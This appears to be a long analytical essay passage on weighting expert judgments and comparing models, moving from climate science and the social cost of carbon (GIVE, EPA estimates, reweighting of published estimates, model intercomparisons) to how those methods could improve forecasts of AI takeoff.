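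The shape of the distribution matters even when everyone accepts the same range. In *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections*, Fuller, Wong and Keller (2017) took one published range for Antarctica's contribution to sea-level rise, 13 to 62 cm by 2100, and interpreted it as three different distributions. After they combined each with a simple ice-sheet model, the 95th percentiles were 48, 55 and 59 cm.

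The best evidence for performance weights comes from cross-validation, in which researchers set the weights using some of a panel's seed questions and test them on the rest. Eggstaff and co-authors did this for every possible split in 62 studies, and the reply reports that performance weights generally beat equal weights. But the test questions were still seed questions, with answers somebody could look up. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* points out that calibrating experts is difficult for events nobody has observed, such as the collapse of an ice sheet.

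### A labeled tail and an untested survey

The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report used the 2019 result but kept it out of its main projections. For very high emissions, the report gave a likely sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 meters by 2100, based on processes rated at medium confidence or higher. It gave a separate low-confidence projection that drew on the expert panel and on a model in which ice cliffs collapse, and it warned policymakers that a rise approaching two meters could not be ruled out. Planners can therefore see which part of the range comes from well-understood processes, which they cannot do with DICE's single damage coefficient.

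Nordhaus's 1994 survey of experts on climate damage had no seed questions to test the experts' accuracy. For 3 °C of warming by 2090, the average answer was a loss of 3.6 percent of world output, while the median was 1.9 percent. The average was higher because the natural scientists gave much higher answers than the economists. Without such a test, readers could choose between the two groups only by which profession they trusted more. Economists have since surveyed one another about the social cost of carbon and used the answers to reweight published estimates.

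Seed questions would have been of limited help to Nordhaus, because his choice of questions could have decided which group's view of climate damage prevailed. He could have asked how much a recent drought had reduced farm output, or what insurers would pay out in the next hurricane season. But economists might have done better on questions about markets, and natural scientists on questions about weather.

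### Expert panels on AI

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, runs the largest effort of this kind for AI. Its panel includes computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry, members of the public and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the monthly surveys, which will continue through 2028, and the institute's plan to track the panelists' accuracy.

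The panel's surveys already include both kinds of question that Cooke's method needs. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes a survey about the possibility that AI's contribution to AI research will cause an explosion of capabilities. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of when general AI will arrive and how METR's time horizons will grow in the near term. The time-horizon forecasts can be checked within months, so those questions can serve as seeds.

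The institute has not yet weighted experts by accuracy in its headline expert forecasts. It usually reports the median expert forecast, which gives every panelist equal weight regardless of accuracy. It sorts members of the public by accuracy and could do the same for the experts as more questions resolve.

The institute has a longer record from an older tournament. In 2022 it asked 169 people 172 questions about threats to humanity, and the outcomes of 38 were known by mid-2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall.

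The ranking looks different for forecasts about AI alone. Benjamin Todd, a writer and one of the panelists, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

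| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
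| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher, surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's but still far too low. He and most other forecasters were right, however, to expect little effect on employment and economic output by now.

The two rankings are compatible, because the tournament's 38 questions also covered subjects such as renewable energy and biological weapons. A panel that used all 38 as seed questions would give superforecasters and experts similar weights, while a panel that used only Todd's questions would favor the experts. AI questions seem more relevant to a takeoff forecast, but whoever runs the panel has to choose the seed questions before scoring anyone.

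### Does accuracy about next year carry over to takeoff?

AI forecasters can collect seed questions much faster than glaciologists can, but many of those questions measure the same thing. If AI progress as a whole speeds up, scores on mathematics, programming and long tasks rise together. Cooke's p-value, however, assumes that each answer is an independent draw from the expert's ranges.

Suppose a forecaster answers ten such questions and every outcome is above their 95th percentile. Their calibration score would be less than one in a trillion. But if all ten outcomes depend entirely on the overall pace of progress, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have a 5 percent chance of missing all ten this way. The ten questions then provide about as much evidence as one, and the cutoff would exclude a forecaster for one piece of bad luck.

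The same problem can make a forecaster look more skilled than they are. Anyone who leaned toward fast progress in 2025 looks skilled in late 2026, whether they had real insight or are habitually optimistic. A fair test needs seed questions from periods when progress slowed as well as when it accelerated. It also needs questions on subjects that change independently of each other, such as chip production, revenue and the results of controlled trials of AI assistance.

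Forecasters also learn, so weights based on their early answers can penalize them for mistakes they no longer make. Todd attributes his early misses to two errors. He had placed his estimates halfway between an older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and he had not appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 percent. He says he had corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

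Even a reliable score may not separate people who disagree about takeoff. In the AI Futures Model, takeoff speed depends partly on whether AI's research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. Two forecasters can disagree about which happens faster yet give identical ranges for next year's time horizons and revenue, and the classical model would weight them equally if those were the seed questions. Better seed questions would be ones that can be resolved soon and on which the two forecasters expect different results. For example, the forecasters could predict how much more progress a company makes when it doubles its researchers' coding speed but not their computing power.

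The Forecasting Research Institute designed its 2022 tournament partly to look for a link between short-term accuracy and long-term forecasts. Such a comparison can show whether forecasters who are accurate on short-term questions hold unusual views about the distant future, but no one can check those views until the outcomes are known.

The takeoff forecasters Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that their scenario had been too fast, while most other forecasts had been too slow. Cooke's classical model could not score this record, because it needs percentiles and the scenario describes a single path. If they had published a 5th and a 95th percentile for each prediction, outsiders could now check whether their ranges were too narrow or too wide.

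### Questions that change with the wording

Experts' answers about advanced AI also depend heavily on how the question is asked. A 2023 survey of AI researchers, led by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could fully take over every occupation. The combined forecasts reached 50 percent in 2047 for the first event and 2116 for the second, although the two sound nearly the same. Respondents' answers also implied later dates when the survey asked how likely an event was by a given year than when it asked for the year by which the event would reach a given probability.

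Seed questions do not solve this problem. A researcher may be well calibrated about next year's score on a named test, where the meaning is clear, and still give answers 69 years apart about general AI. Their accuracy on the seed questions would measure a skill they aren't using on the target question.

The glaciologists had a milder version of the same problem, even though they were estimating physical quantities. Four of the 22 had counted all the ice flowing out of the ice sheets, including ice already below the level at which it would float, which does not raise sea level. The organizers discovered the confusion only during the second workshop. Because one of the four had a large weight, they had to correct that expert's figures using an ice-sheet model. An AI panel could check for such confusion by asking each question in two wordings and sending inconsistent answers back to the expert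 before scoring anything.

Given these difficulties, a weighted panel may be better used to estimate the inputs to a takeoff model than the length of takeoff. Experts could estimate next year's growth in time horizons, the current speedup from AI coding tools and the supply of chips, all of which resemble questions with known answers. The model would then calculate the length of takeoff from those estimates. Inputs such as the time horizon needed to replace a company's programmers would still be guesses, and the weights would be less informative about them.

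The panel's questions about joint extremes, which don't depend on the weights, would also be useful. Suppose a very fast takeoff requires both research taste and computing power to grow faster than an expert's 95th percentile for each. If the two are independent, the chance is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. If the expert thinks extreme growth in one would make extreme growth in the other 50 percent likely, the chance is 2.5 percent, ten times as high. A forecaster who draws each input independently in a simulation assumes the lower figure, perhaps without having considered whether the inputs are related.

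## Rebuilding and reweighting the social cost of carbon

A government that regulates emissions has to put a value on them before anyone has settled which damage estimate is right. In 2008 a US appeals court sent a fuel-economy rule back to the Department of Transportation because the rule's analysis had ignored the benefit of cutting carbon dioxide. The court accepted that estimates of this benefit varied but ruled that it was "certainly not zero", according to the Environmental Protection Agency's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023). In 2009, officials from several agencies formed a working group to agree on a figure. Economists have since tried to correct that figure, some by rebuilding the model behind it and others by reweighting published estimates.

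### Three averaged models

For the figures it published in 2010, the working group ran three IAMs (DICE, PAGE and FUND) on the same assumptions about population, economic growth and emissions, and averaged the results. For a ton emitted in 2010, the average was $35 at a discount rate of 2.5 percent, $21 at 3 percent and $5 at 5 percent. The group added a fourth value of $65, the 95th percentile of all three models' results at 3 percent, to represent higher-than-expected harm from warming (Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon, 2015).

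The fourth value, the 95th percentile, was included to allow for bad outcomes and was three times the central figure. But it came from the same three models, so if none of them includes deaths from wildfire smoke, the 95th percentile omits those deaths just as the average does.

Averaging complete models also made revisions hard to follow. In 2013 the group switched to newer versions of the three models without changing its method, and the central value for a ton emitted in 2015 rose from $24 to $37. Critics called the increase excessive. *Omitted Damages* (Howard, 2014) argued that $37 was a lower bound and listed the harms that the models left out. Howard wrote it for a joint project of two environmental groups and a policy institute, but the list is useful regardless. Its main weakness is that the summary table doesn't give the size of each harm, so it includes both Lyme disease and unknown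 catastrophes without showing how much each matters.

The working group then asked the National Academies for advice. *Valuing Climate Damages* (2017), the National Academies' report, proposed replacing the three averaged models with a single framework that had separate modules for the economy and its emissions, the climate, damages and discounting. The National Academies wanted specialists to help keep their own field's module up to date.

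### From $44 to $185

A team led by the research institute Resources for the Future built such a framework, the Greenhouse Gas Impact Value Estimator (GIVE). *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (Rennert, Errickson and colleagues, 2022) describes its modules. Projections of population, economic growth and emissions run to 2300 and combine statistical models with experts' forecasts. A simple climate model and a sea-level model turn the emissions into physical changes. The damage module covers farming, coasts, energy use in buildings, and deaths from heat and cold. The team ran the full model 10,000 times, drawing different values for the uncertain quantities each time.

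The discount rate varies from run to run with economic growth:

r = ρ + η · g

Here ρ is the rate at which people discount the future because it is later, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. The preferred settings are 0.2 percent for ρ and 1.24 for η. The discount rate is then about 2.1 percent if consumption grows by 1.5 percent a year, and about 0.8 percent if it grows by 0.5 percent, so harm counts for more in futures where people stay poor.

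Rennert and colleagues started from the 2016 version of DICE and replaced its parts in steps.

| Version | Mean social cost of carbon | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| DICE, 2016 version | $44 | |
| GIVE with DICE's damage function, 3% near-term discount rate | $59 | Climate model, projections of the economy and emissions, discounting tied to growth |
| GIVE with its own damage module, 3% | $80 | Damage in four sectors |
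| GIVE with its own damage module, 2% | $185 | Lower discount rate |

The final estimate has a 5th to 95th percentile range of $44 to $413. Three quarters of the increase comes from the lower discount rate, and much less comes from better damage estimates. The team chose the lower rate because real interest rates had fallen for decades.

The exact shares depend on the order of the steps. EPA reports that GIVE produces an estimate of $152 with DICE's damage function and a 2 percent discount rate. If the team had lowered the discount rate before changing the damage module, the lower rate would have added $93 and the new module $33, instead of $105 and $21. Lowering the discount rate multiplies the damage already in the model, so its share is larger when it comes last.

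Within the $185, deaths account for $90, farming for $84, energy for $9 and sea-level rise for $2. The coastal figure is low partly because the worst flooding is far in the future, and partly because the module assumes that people on each of more than 12,000 stretches of coast choose the cheapest response, knowing exactly how far the sea will rise. In practice, towns tend to act after a flood. Better ice-sheet estimates would therefore barely change GIVE's result unless somebody also replaced its coastal module.

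### EPA's $190 and what it leaves out

In 2023 EPA used the new design for its own estimate. It adopted the same projections, climate model and approach to discounting, then ran them with three damage modules. One came from GIVE, one from the Climate Impact Lab, and the third was Howard and Sterner's curve, fitted to published damage studies. EPA averaged the three results and got $190 for a ton emitted in 2020 at a 2 percent near-term discount rate, $120 at 2.5 percent and $340 at 1.5 percent.

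This is still an average of three results, but they differ only in the damage module, so a reader can trace any disagreement to it. At a 2 percent discount rate the totals are close, at $190, $190 and $200, but they conceal large differences between GIVE and the Climate Impact Lab's module over where the harm falls. For a ton emitted in 2030, GIVE attributes $103 to farming and the Lab's module only $4. The Lab's module attributes $179 to health, compared with $104 in GIVE, and another $47 to lost labor productivity, which GIVE omits.

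DICE-2023's estimate of $176 at a constant 2 percent discount rate is also close, but nearly half of its damage comes from the entries for tipping points and judgment, and GIVE includes almost nothing for either. The similar totals are therefore weak evidence that any of the models includes the right components.

EPA added no allowance for missing damage. It used Howard and Sterner's curve without the 25 percent markup that they and Nordhaus had routinely applied. It acknowledged that leaving out a harm amounts to valuing it at zero, concluded that its estimates were probably too low, and published a long list of what was missing. The list separates entries that the models represent explicitly from those they represent partly or not at all. The accompanying discussion gives the direction of the effect for many entries and its size for a few.

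| Missing or partly missing | Effect on the estimate | Size, where EPA cites one |
|---|---|---|
| Climate tipping points | Higher | 24.5% on average, from the eight-point study |
| Loss of species | Higher | About 20%, in the FUND model |
| Deaths from ozone that methane helps form | Higher, for methane only | $1,800 per ton of methane |
| Lasting damage to economic growth | Higher | None |
| Coastal towns that adapt late or badly | Higher | None |
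| Deaths from storms, wildfire and air pollution | Higher | None |

The ozone entry shows why the size of an omission matters. EPA's estimate for a ton of methane emitted in 2020 is $1,600 at the 2 percent discount rate, and the omitted ozone effect is larger than that entire estimate. A reader who knew only that including ozone would raise the estimate could easily have treated it as a detail.

Even when the missing processes have estimated sizes, these can't simply be added up, because EPA's models already include some of the processes. Its climate model reflects some loss of sea ice and some slowing of the Atlantic circulation, and its sea-level models simulate the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets. Adding the full 24.5 percent for tipping points would count these four again. This overlap is small, because the four nearly cancel in the original study and together add only 1.6 percentage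 points. But EPA was less sure whether the climate model also captures thawing permafrost, which accounts for 8.4 points.

Some omissions work in the other direction. For example, people who see the damage may vote for stronger climate policy, which would reduce emissions. EPA thought its emissions projections already allowed for this because the experts behind them had considered future policy.

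### No official estimate in 2026

The United States no longer has an official social cost of carbon. President Trump disbanded the working group in 2017, Biden revived it in 2021, and Trump disbanded it again in 2025. That May, Clark, the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies not to put a money value on greenhouse gas emissions, except in the few cases where the law might require it. He argued in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (2025) that the uncertainties were too great and that dollar figures would mislead the public.

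Clark listed eight uncertainties, including future economic growth, the right discount rate and whether human emissions are changing the climate at all. Climate scientists do not seriously doubt that they are. The objection about the discount rate is stronger, since EPA's figures range from $120 to $340 depending on that choice alone. But uncertainty about the size of a harm is no reason to think it is zero, and a benefit with no dollar value is easy to overlook beside costs that have one. Clark also doesn't say which way each uncertainty would move the estimate, or by how much, so an agency can't use the list to judge whether EPA's $190 estimate is too high or too low.

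In February 2026 EPA also repealed its endangerment finding, the 2009 decision that greenhouse gases threaten public health, which had been the legal basis for limiting emissions from cars. EPA expects repealing the car standards to save Americans money, but Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (August 2026) estimates that it will cost them more than $700 billion over 25 years. The social cost of carbon still appears in state policy. Pope's *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?* (October 2026) reports that the new energy plan from Virginia's governor refers to it.

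### Reweighting 1,823 estimates

GIVE still lacks most tipping points and any lasting effect of warming on growth. Other researchers have modeled these, usually by adding one or two features to a simple IAM such as DICE. In *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon*, Moore, Drupp and colleagues (2024) tried to use all this work at once without building another model.

They searched 2,839 abstracts and found 147 studies from 2000 to 2020 with 1,823 estimates. For each estimate they recorded 31 characteristics, such as the discount rate and whether the model included any of nine structural features. These features include tipping points, damage to growth, extra weight for harm to poor people, and limits on how far money can make up for lost nature. When every study is weighted equally, the mean estimate is $132 and the median is $39.

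This average mostly reflects what researchers found convenient or interesting to model. Reweighting addresses this by making some studies count for more, without running a new model. Suppose 90 studies leave out damage to growth and average $100, while ten include it and average $300. The plain average is $120. If experts think there is a 60 percent chance a good model should include growth damage, the reweighted average is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 300, or $220.

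With 31 characteristics, the calculation needs more machinery. Moore and colleagues used a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees:

1. Each tree starts from a random sample of the 1,823 estimates. It splits them into two groups on whichever characteristic best separates high estimates from low ones, out of ten chosen at random, and repeats this within each group.
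2. Every path through a tree ends at a small set of published estimates with similar characteristics. The team grew 500 trees and kept 403.
3. The team drew about 1,800 combinations of features and discount rates, with probabilities based on surveys of experts.
4. It ran each combination through every tree and pooled the published estimates at the ends of the paths.

The pooled distribution has a mean of $283, a median of $185 and a 5th to 95th percentile range of $32 to $874. As a check, the team used the random forest to estimate the social cost of carbon for a model resembling the 2016 version of DICE. Half of the estimates were between $25 and $71, and the published DICE figure was $43.

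### Where the weights come from

Moore and colleagues based the probabilities for the nine features on a survey of researchers who wrote the 147 studies. They invited 176 of these researchers, and 48 completed the survey. It asked how far they agreed that including each feature improves estimates, and Moore and colleagues used a statistical model to convert the answers into probabilities. These averaged between 58 and 69 percent, while the features appeared in the published studies between 2 and 23 percent of the time. The discount rates came from an earlier survey of economists, whose average was 2.3 percent, compared with 3.4 percent in the literature.

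The method depends on these opinions being right, and nobody has tested them. Agreeing that a feature improves a model is also different from giving it a 65 percent chance of belonging there. Someone might think that warming slows growth but that existing studies measure the effect badly, and the survey answers couldn't show the difference between that view and disbelief in the effect itself. Weighting harm to the poor more heavily more than doubles the typical estimate, but it is an ethical choice, so evidence alone cannot settle whether it belongs.

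One survey question, about the average estimate in the authors' own literature, happened to have a known answer. The authors' mean answer was $60, less than half of the $132 that the team had measured. This isn't a fair seed question, because the respondents may have weighted the studies differently or had the official figure of about $50 in mind, but the gap is still a reason for caution about their other answers.

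Moore and colleagues are reassured by a different comparison. Their survey respondents' best estimate of the true social cost of carbon averaged $142, a little over twice their $60, and reweighting also roughly doubled the mean of the literature. But the same respondents supplied both the $142 and the probabilities for the nine features, so the two results are not independent.

The result depends only partly on the experts' views on structure. With the other settings unchanged, the forest gives a mean of $186 if none of the nine features is present and $367 if all are. So even if the experts were entirely wrong about structure, the result would still exceed the $132 in the literature, because of the lower discount rates and other choices such as favoring recent studies.

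The choice of statistical method makes a larger difference. The team also tried a regression, which estimates each feature's percentage effect and combines the effects, and got a mean of $633. Several features each raise the estimate by about 50 percent, and four such increases multiply it by five if they compound fully. The forest can't extrapolate in this way. When no published study has a given combination of features, it averages the nearest studies. Its estimate will be too low if missing features reinforce one another, and the regression's will be too high if they overlap. Only models that combine several features can show which estimate is closer, and such models are rare.

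### A small group of authors

Tol (2025), in *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon*, drew nearly the opposite lesson from a similar collection. Richard Tol, who developed FUND, has gathered estimates for two decades, and the latest version covers 1980 to 2023. The weighted mean is $207 per ton of carbon, or about $56 per ton of carbon dioxide. (The article prints $759, having multiplied by 3.67 where it should have divided.)

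Tol found that ten people had written almost half the papers. Of the 332 authors, 116 belonged to a single network of co-authors that included Nordhaus and Tol. Almost half the papers came from the United States and a fifth from Britain, and none came from Africa or Latin America. A count of 1,823 estimates therefore greatly overstates the independent evidence. Moore and colleagues adjusted for shared authors and got a similar distribution, but this adjustment does not correct for an assumption nearly everyone has copied from DICE.

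Tol also suspects that the publication process has raised the average estimate. Two journals publish significantly higher estimates than the rest, and authors tend not to cite earlier high estimates, perhaps to make their own look new. This evidence is thin, because Tol's analysis found little sign that journals select papers by their assumptions, and failing to cite a high estimate does not by itself raise the average. Tol's regression also shows that Tol's own papers report lower estimates than most.

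Both complaints could be right, since modelers may neglect features that would raise the estimate and journals may favor high results from existing models. Reweighting by model structure would correct only for the neglected features. If journals had published only the highest estimates that include damage to economic growth, the random forest would give those inflated estimates more weight.

### Modules, lists and weights for takeoff

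AI forecasters could adopt replaceable modules now. GATE already has three, but a shared framework would also standardize each module's inputs and outputs, so that another team could replace the chip-supply equations without changing the rest. Forecasters could then publish a table like GIVE's, showing the length of takeoff after each replacement. The AI Futures Project's breakdown of its five-year revision was a step toward such a table.

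In such tables, the effect credited to each change can depend on the order of the steps. Suppose that a model gives a takeoff of four years, that more realistic chip supply makes it 1.5 times as long, and that harder research doubles it, for a new length of 12 years. If the forecaster changes chips first, chips add two years and research adds six, but if research comes first, each adds four. Moore and colleagues averaged over 30 random orders to handle this, and a takeoff modeler could do the same with almost no extra work.

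A published list of omissions is equally practical. The GATE paper lists the model's gaps and often gives the direction of the error, but mostly not its size. A forecaster can roughly estimate the size by adding one missing process to the model, rerunning it and recording the change. The list should also state whether the model already includes part of the process, as EPA does for tipping points. If nobody can estimate the size even roughly, leaving it blank lets other researchers see what to work on.

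Reweighting isn't yet possible for takeoff because the literature is too small. Four prominent models are Davidson's from 2023, the one published with *AI 2027*, GATE and the AI Futures Model. They aren't fully independent, since the AI Futures Model is a rebuild of the *AI 2027* model by the same team, and GATE takes its automation curve from Davidson. Even with smaller models included, the total would fall far short of 147 studies. The models also differ in many ways at once, so a random forest could not be used to identify which difference changed the predicted date.

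Forecasters could generate the missing estimates themselves by building switches into one model. For example, one switch could let AI speed up chip production, and another could make research wait for slow experiments.

| | Experiments don't limit research | Experiments limit research |
|---|---|---|
| AI doesn't speed up chip production | 4 years | 8 years |
| AI speeds up chip production | 3 years | 5 years |

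If experts give the chip effect a 60 percent chance and the experiment limit a 70 percent chance, and the two are independent, the weighted average is 5.4 years. Lowering the chance of the experiment limit to 40 percent reduces the average to 4.5 years. A reader who distrusts the experts can apply other weights to the same four numbers. The table also shows an interaction that separate studies would not reveal, since faster chip production saves one year without the experiment limit and three years with it.

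Testing every combination of six on/off switches would take 64 runs, which is few for a model that already runs thousands of simulations. However, any errors in the rest of the model would affect all 64 runs.

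## Running several models on the same inputs

If a takeoff model has an error in equations that its switches don't change, running a second model on the same inputs might expose it, but adding more switches would not. Climate and energy modelers have organized such exercises for decades and call them model intercomparisons.

Stanford University's Energy Modeling Forum published its first study in 1977. *Towards an open model intercomparison platform for integrated assessment models scenarios* (Fujimori, Krey and colleagues, 2025) reports that ten models estimated the cost of controlling carbon emissions in the forum's early comparison of climate IAMs, published in 1993, and that by 2013 a single study had 18 models. The organizers of a comparison first write a protocol listing the scenarios every team must run and the variables it must report. The protocol can also fix some inputs, such as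 population. If one team assumes nine billion people in 2100 and another assumes twelve billion, it is hard to tell how much of the difference in their emissions comes from their equations.

The teams then run their own models and submit the results in a common format. In recent comparisons, the organizers have compared the first years of the results with historical statistics, looked for changes that could not happen so soon, such as a sudden jump in the number of nuclear plants, and checked that subtotals add up. They release the data after publishing a paper.

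Many of these results end up in the IPCC's scenario database. Over 22 months, modelers submitted 2,266 scenarios with global data for the panel's sixth assessment, according to Kikstra et al. (2022), *The IPCC Sixth Assessment Report WGIII climate assessment of mitigation pathways*. About 70 percent of the scenarios in the database came from intercomparisons, by Fujimori and colleagues' count.

### The same heat in three climate modules

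Full scenarios change many things at once, so modelers also use diagnostic runs, which give every model the same simple input to isolate one part of the model. *On the physics of three integrated assessment models* (Calel and Stainforth, 2017) did this for DICE, FUND and PAGE, whose results US officials had averaged to get the social cost of carbon. It gave each model's climate module the same path of radiative forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap, so that differences in how the models represent the economy or the carbon cycle could not affect the result.

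On the highest of four forcing paths, the models' temperatures differed by up to 0.39 °C in 2100 and 1.61 °C in 2300. With Nordhaus's damage function and a 5 percent discount rate, the gap led to a $6 trillion difference in damages, which averaged about $54 trillion.

To find the cause, Calel and Stainforth first had to translate the models into common terms. FUND and PAGE describe how slowly the climate responds as a number of years, while DICE uses coefficients that depend on the heat capacity of the ocean. All three turn out to be versions of one energy balance:

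rate of warming = (F − b · T) / C

Here F is the forcing, T is the warming so far, b is the extra heat that escapes to space for each degree of warming, and C is the heat needed to warm the system by one degree. FUND and PAGE use this equation alone, and DICE adds a second one for the deep ocean.

After the translation, each model could run with another's parameter values. FUND and PAGE then gave almost identical temperatures, while DICE diverged from them after a few decades. With most of the parameter sets, the temperature gap between the models in 2100 shrank to 0.3 °C or less. Calel and Stainforth concluded that most of the original disagreement came from parameter values, although the deep ocean equation also mattered in the long run.

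### Six models and three uncertain inputs

A comparison can also show whether the choice of model matters more than the choice of inputs. In *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change* (2018), Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues tested this by varying population growth, productivity growth and climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) in six IAMs.

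Some of the models were too slow to run thousands of times, so the team split the work into two tracks. In the first, each modeling group ran its model with every combination of five values for each of three inputs, or 125 runs. The team then fitted a quadratic formula to each model's results, which it could use in place of the model. For temperature in 2100, the formulas explained more than 99.5 percent of the variation.

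In the second track, the team estimated how likely different input values were. They took population growth from demographers' projections and climate sensitivity from a published study. For productivity, they surveyed economists who study growth, and 13 gave complete answers. They then drew a million combinations of inputs and ran them through each model's formula.

Median warming by 2100 ranged from 3.6 °C to 4.2 °C across the six models, which is narrow compared with the spread within each model. In DICE, for example, the 5th to 95th percentile range was 2.3 to 5.9 °C. The table shows how much of the total uncertainty came from differences between the models' averages. Gillingham and colleagues report ratios of standard deviations, and squaring them gives shares of the variance.

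| Output | Standard deviation of model averages, as a share of the total | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| World output, 2100 | 14% | 2% |
| Temperature, 2100 | 26% | 7% |
| Emissions, 2100 | 38% | 14% |
| Climate damage, 2100 (three models) | 45% | 20% |
| Social cost of carbon, 2020 (three models) | 80% | 64% |

The spread between the models understated the uncertainty about temperature by a factor of almost four. Of the three inputs, productivity growth contributed the most to the uncertainty in nearly every output, and Gillingham and colleagues note that it was also the least carefully studied.

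The study concludes that uncertainty about parameters matters more than uncertainty about structure, except for the social cost of carbon. This conclusion is limited because the models' economic output was similar by design. The models had no comparable parameter for technology, so each group adjusted its own settings until income per person grew at the required rate. The averages also leave out differences at the extremes, where the 99.9th percentile for warming ranges from 6.2 °C in one model to 8.5 °C in two others.

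The exception is the social cost of carbon, the output that matters most for policy. Its median was $18 in DICE and $2 in FUND, which has a very different damage function. The team did not vary the damage function because only three of the six models calculated climate damage. Model structure looked unimportant for outputs where the models had similar equations or matched inputs, but it dominated where these differed.

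### Why models agree

Similar results are good evidence only if the models could easily have differed. The six models gave between 3.75 and 4.25 °C of warming by 2100 when each group used its standard inputs. Gillingham and colleagues suspect that earlier comparisons helped cause this agreement, because modelers may have revised their work to give similar baselines. A group whose result is far from the rest has an obvious reason to look for a mistake that a group in the middle lacks.

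Models also share parts. Many of the IAMs that calculate the cheapest route to a climate target use the same simple climate model, MAGICC, so an error in it would affect all of them in the same way. Many models use the same population projections.

Calel and Stainforth found a case where agreement between models was probably misleading. When they put the models in common terms, warming the surface by 1 °C took between 1.42 and 1.73 billion joules per square meter in FUND, PAGE and two versions of DICE. These figures are within about 20 percent of one another, but an observational study's central estimate is about 0.8 billion. That study's uncertainty range includes the models' values, so they could still be right, but someone who compared only the models would have thought the quantity was well known.

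Some models also contribute far more results to a database than others. The Norwegian climate research center CICERO reports that one model, REMIND, supplied 42 percent of the scenarios that limit warming to 1.5 °C in the IPCC's sixth assessment. Removing REMIND's scenarios changes the median emissions path, which readers might take for the typical view of the field. In *AR6 scenarios database*, Peters, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2023) warn that the way the IPCC collects scenarios favors particular models and that statistics drawn from the scenarios may mean little.

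*A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles of opportunity*, by Beath, Smith and colleagues, proposes reducing the weight of the largest contributors. Giving every model the same weight would not be enough, because two models that share most of their equations would still count as two. Weighting also cannot add models that are missing from the database. Gusheva et al. (2024) recount the criticism that the database's reporting template was designed for IAMs and discouraged submissions from models with other variables.

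In October 2025, Fujimori and colleagues proposed in *Nature Climate Change* opening model comparisons to anyone with an IAM. Stanford's forum invited modelers it knew, and EU-funded comparisons, which have supplied most of the recent scenarios, generally require teams to belong to the project. Under the proposal, a central organization would endorse ideas for comparisons, and the organizers would publish each draft protocol for comment before anyone ran it. Outsiders could point out flaws, and teams could request changes that would let their models take part. Climate scientists already compare their physical models of the Earth in a similar way.

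The plan would need money and staff, especially for checking data from inexperienced teams, and Fujimori and colleagues expect a gradual transition. The plan would do more to widen participation than to make the models independent, because a new team that starts from established code adds another set of results but keeps that code's errors.

### Takeoff results on different inputs

Published dates from AI takeoff models may not be directly comparable, because they depend on the inputs chosen. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model gave 2040 for general AI with the inputs he chose in 2023. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and with updated inputs the same model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE gives 2034 with its median parameters.

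New inputs therefore shifted one model's results by roughly a decade, while the results of the updated model and GATE are only a few years apart. This resembles the result for climate models, but two models are too few to establish a pattern, and part of the agreement may come from the automation curve the two models share.

Two other results are about a software intelligence explosion. In the AI Futures Model, research taste alone makes successive doublings faster in 38 percent of simulations. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) finds a software intelligence explosion in 49 percent of draws from a different model. Averaging these percentages or treating them as rival estimates of one probability would be a mistake.

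| | AI Futures Model | Tadepalli's model |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 38% of simulations | 49% of draws |
| Who does the research | AI alone | AI and people, with AI's share rising but never reaching 100% |
| What has to improve | AI's research taste | The share of research tasks AI can do, and its output per unit of compute |
| Better-than-human taste | Drives the acceleration | Counts only as higher efficiency |
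| Compute for experiments | Limits research | Not in the model |

A future could pass either test and fail the other. For example, if AI developed far better taste than any person but became only slightly cheaper to run, the first model might show acceleration and the second would not. The 49 percent is a share of draws from input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, and Tadepalli stresses that it is not the probability of an explosion. The same caution applies to the 38 percent.

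### Tadepalli's two conditions

Many growth models, including earlier models of takeoff, measure research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Comparing several models that share this assumption would not reveal the problem.

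Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks that complement one another. AI can improve in capability, which is the share of the tasks it can do, or in efficiency, which is how much research it produces per unit of compute on those tasks. The compute in question runs AI researchers, and both it and the number of human researchers stay fixed. The technology level A changes according to

growth rate of A = δ · R^λ · A^(−β)

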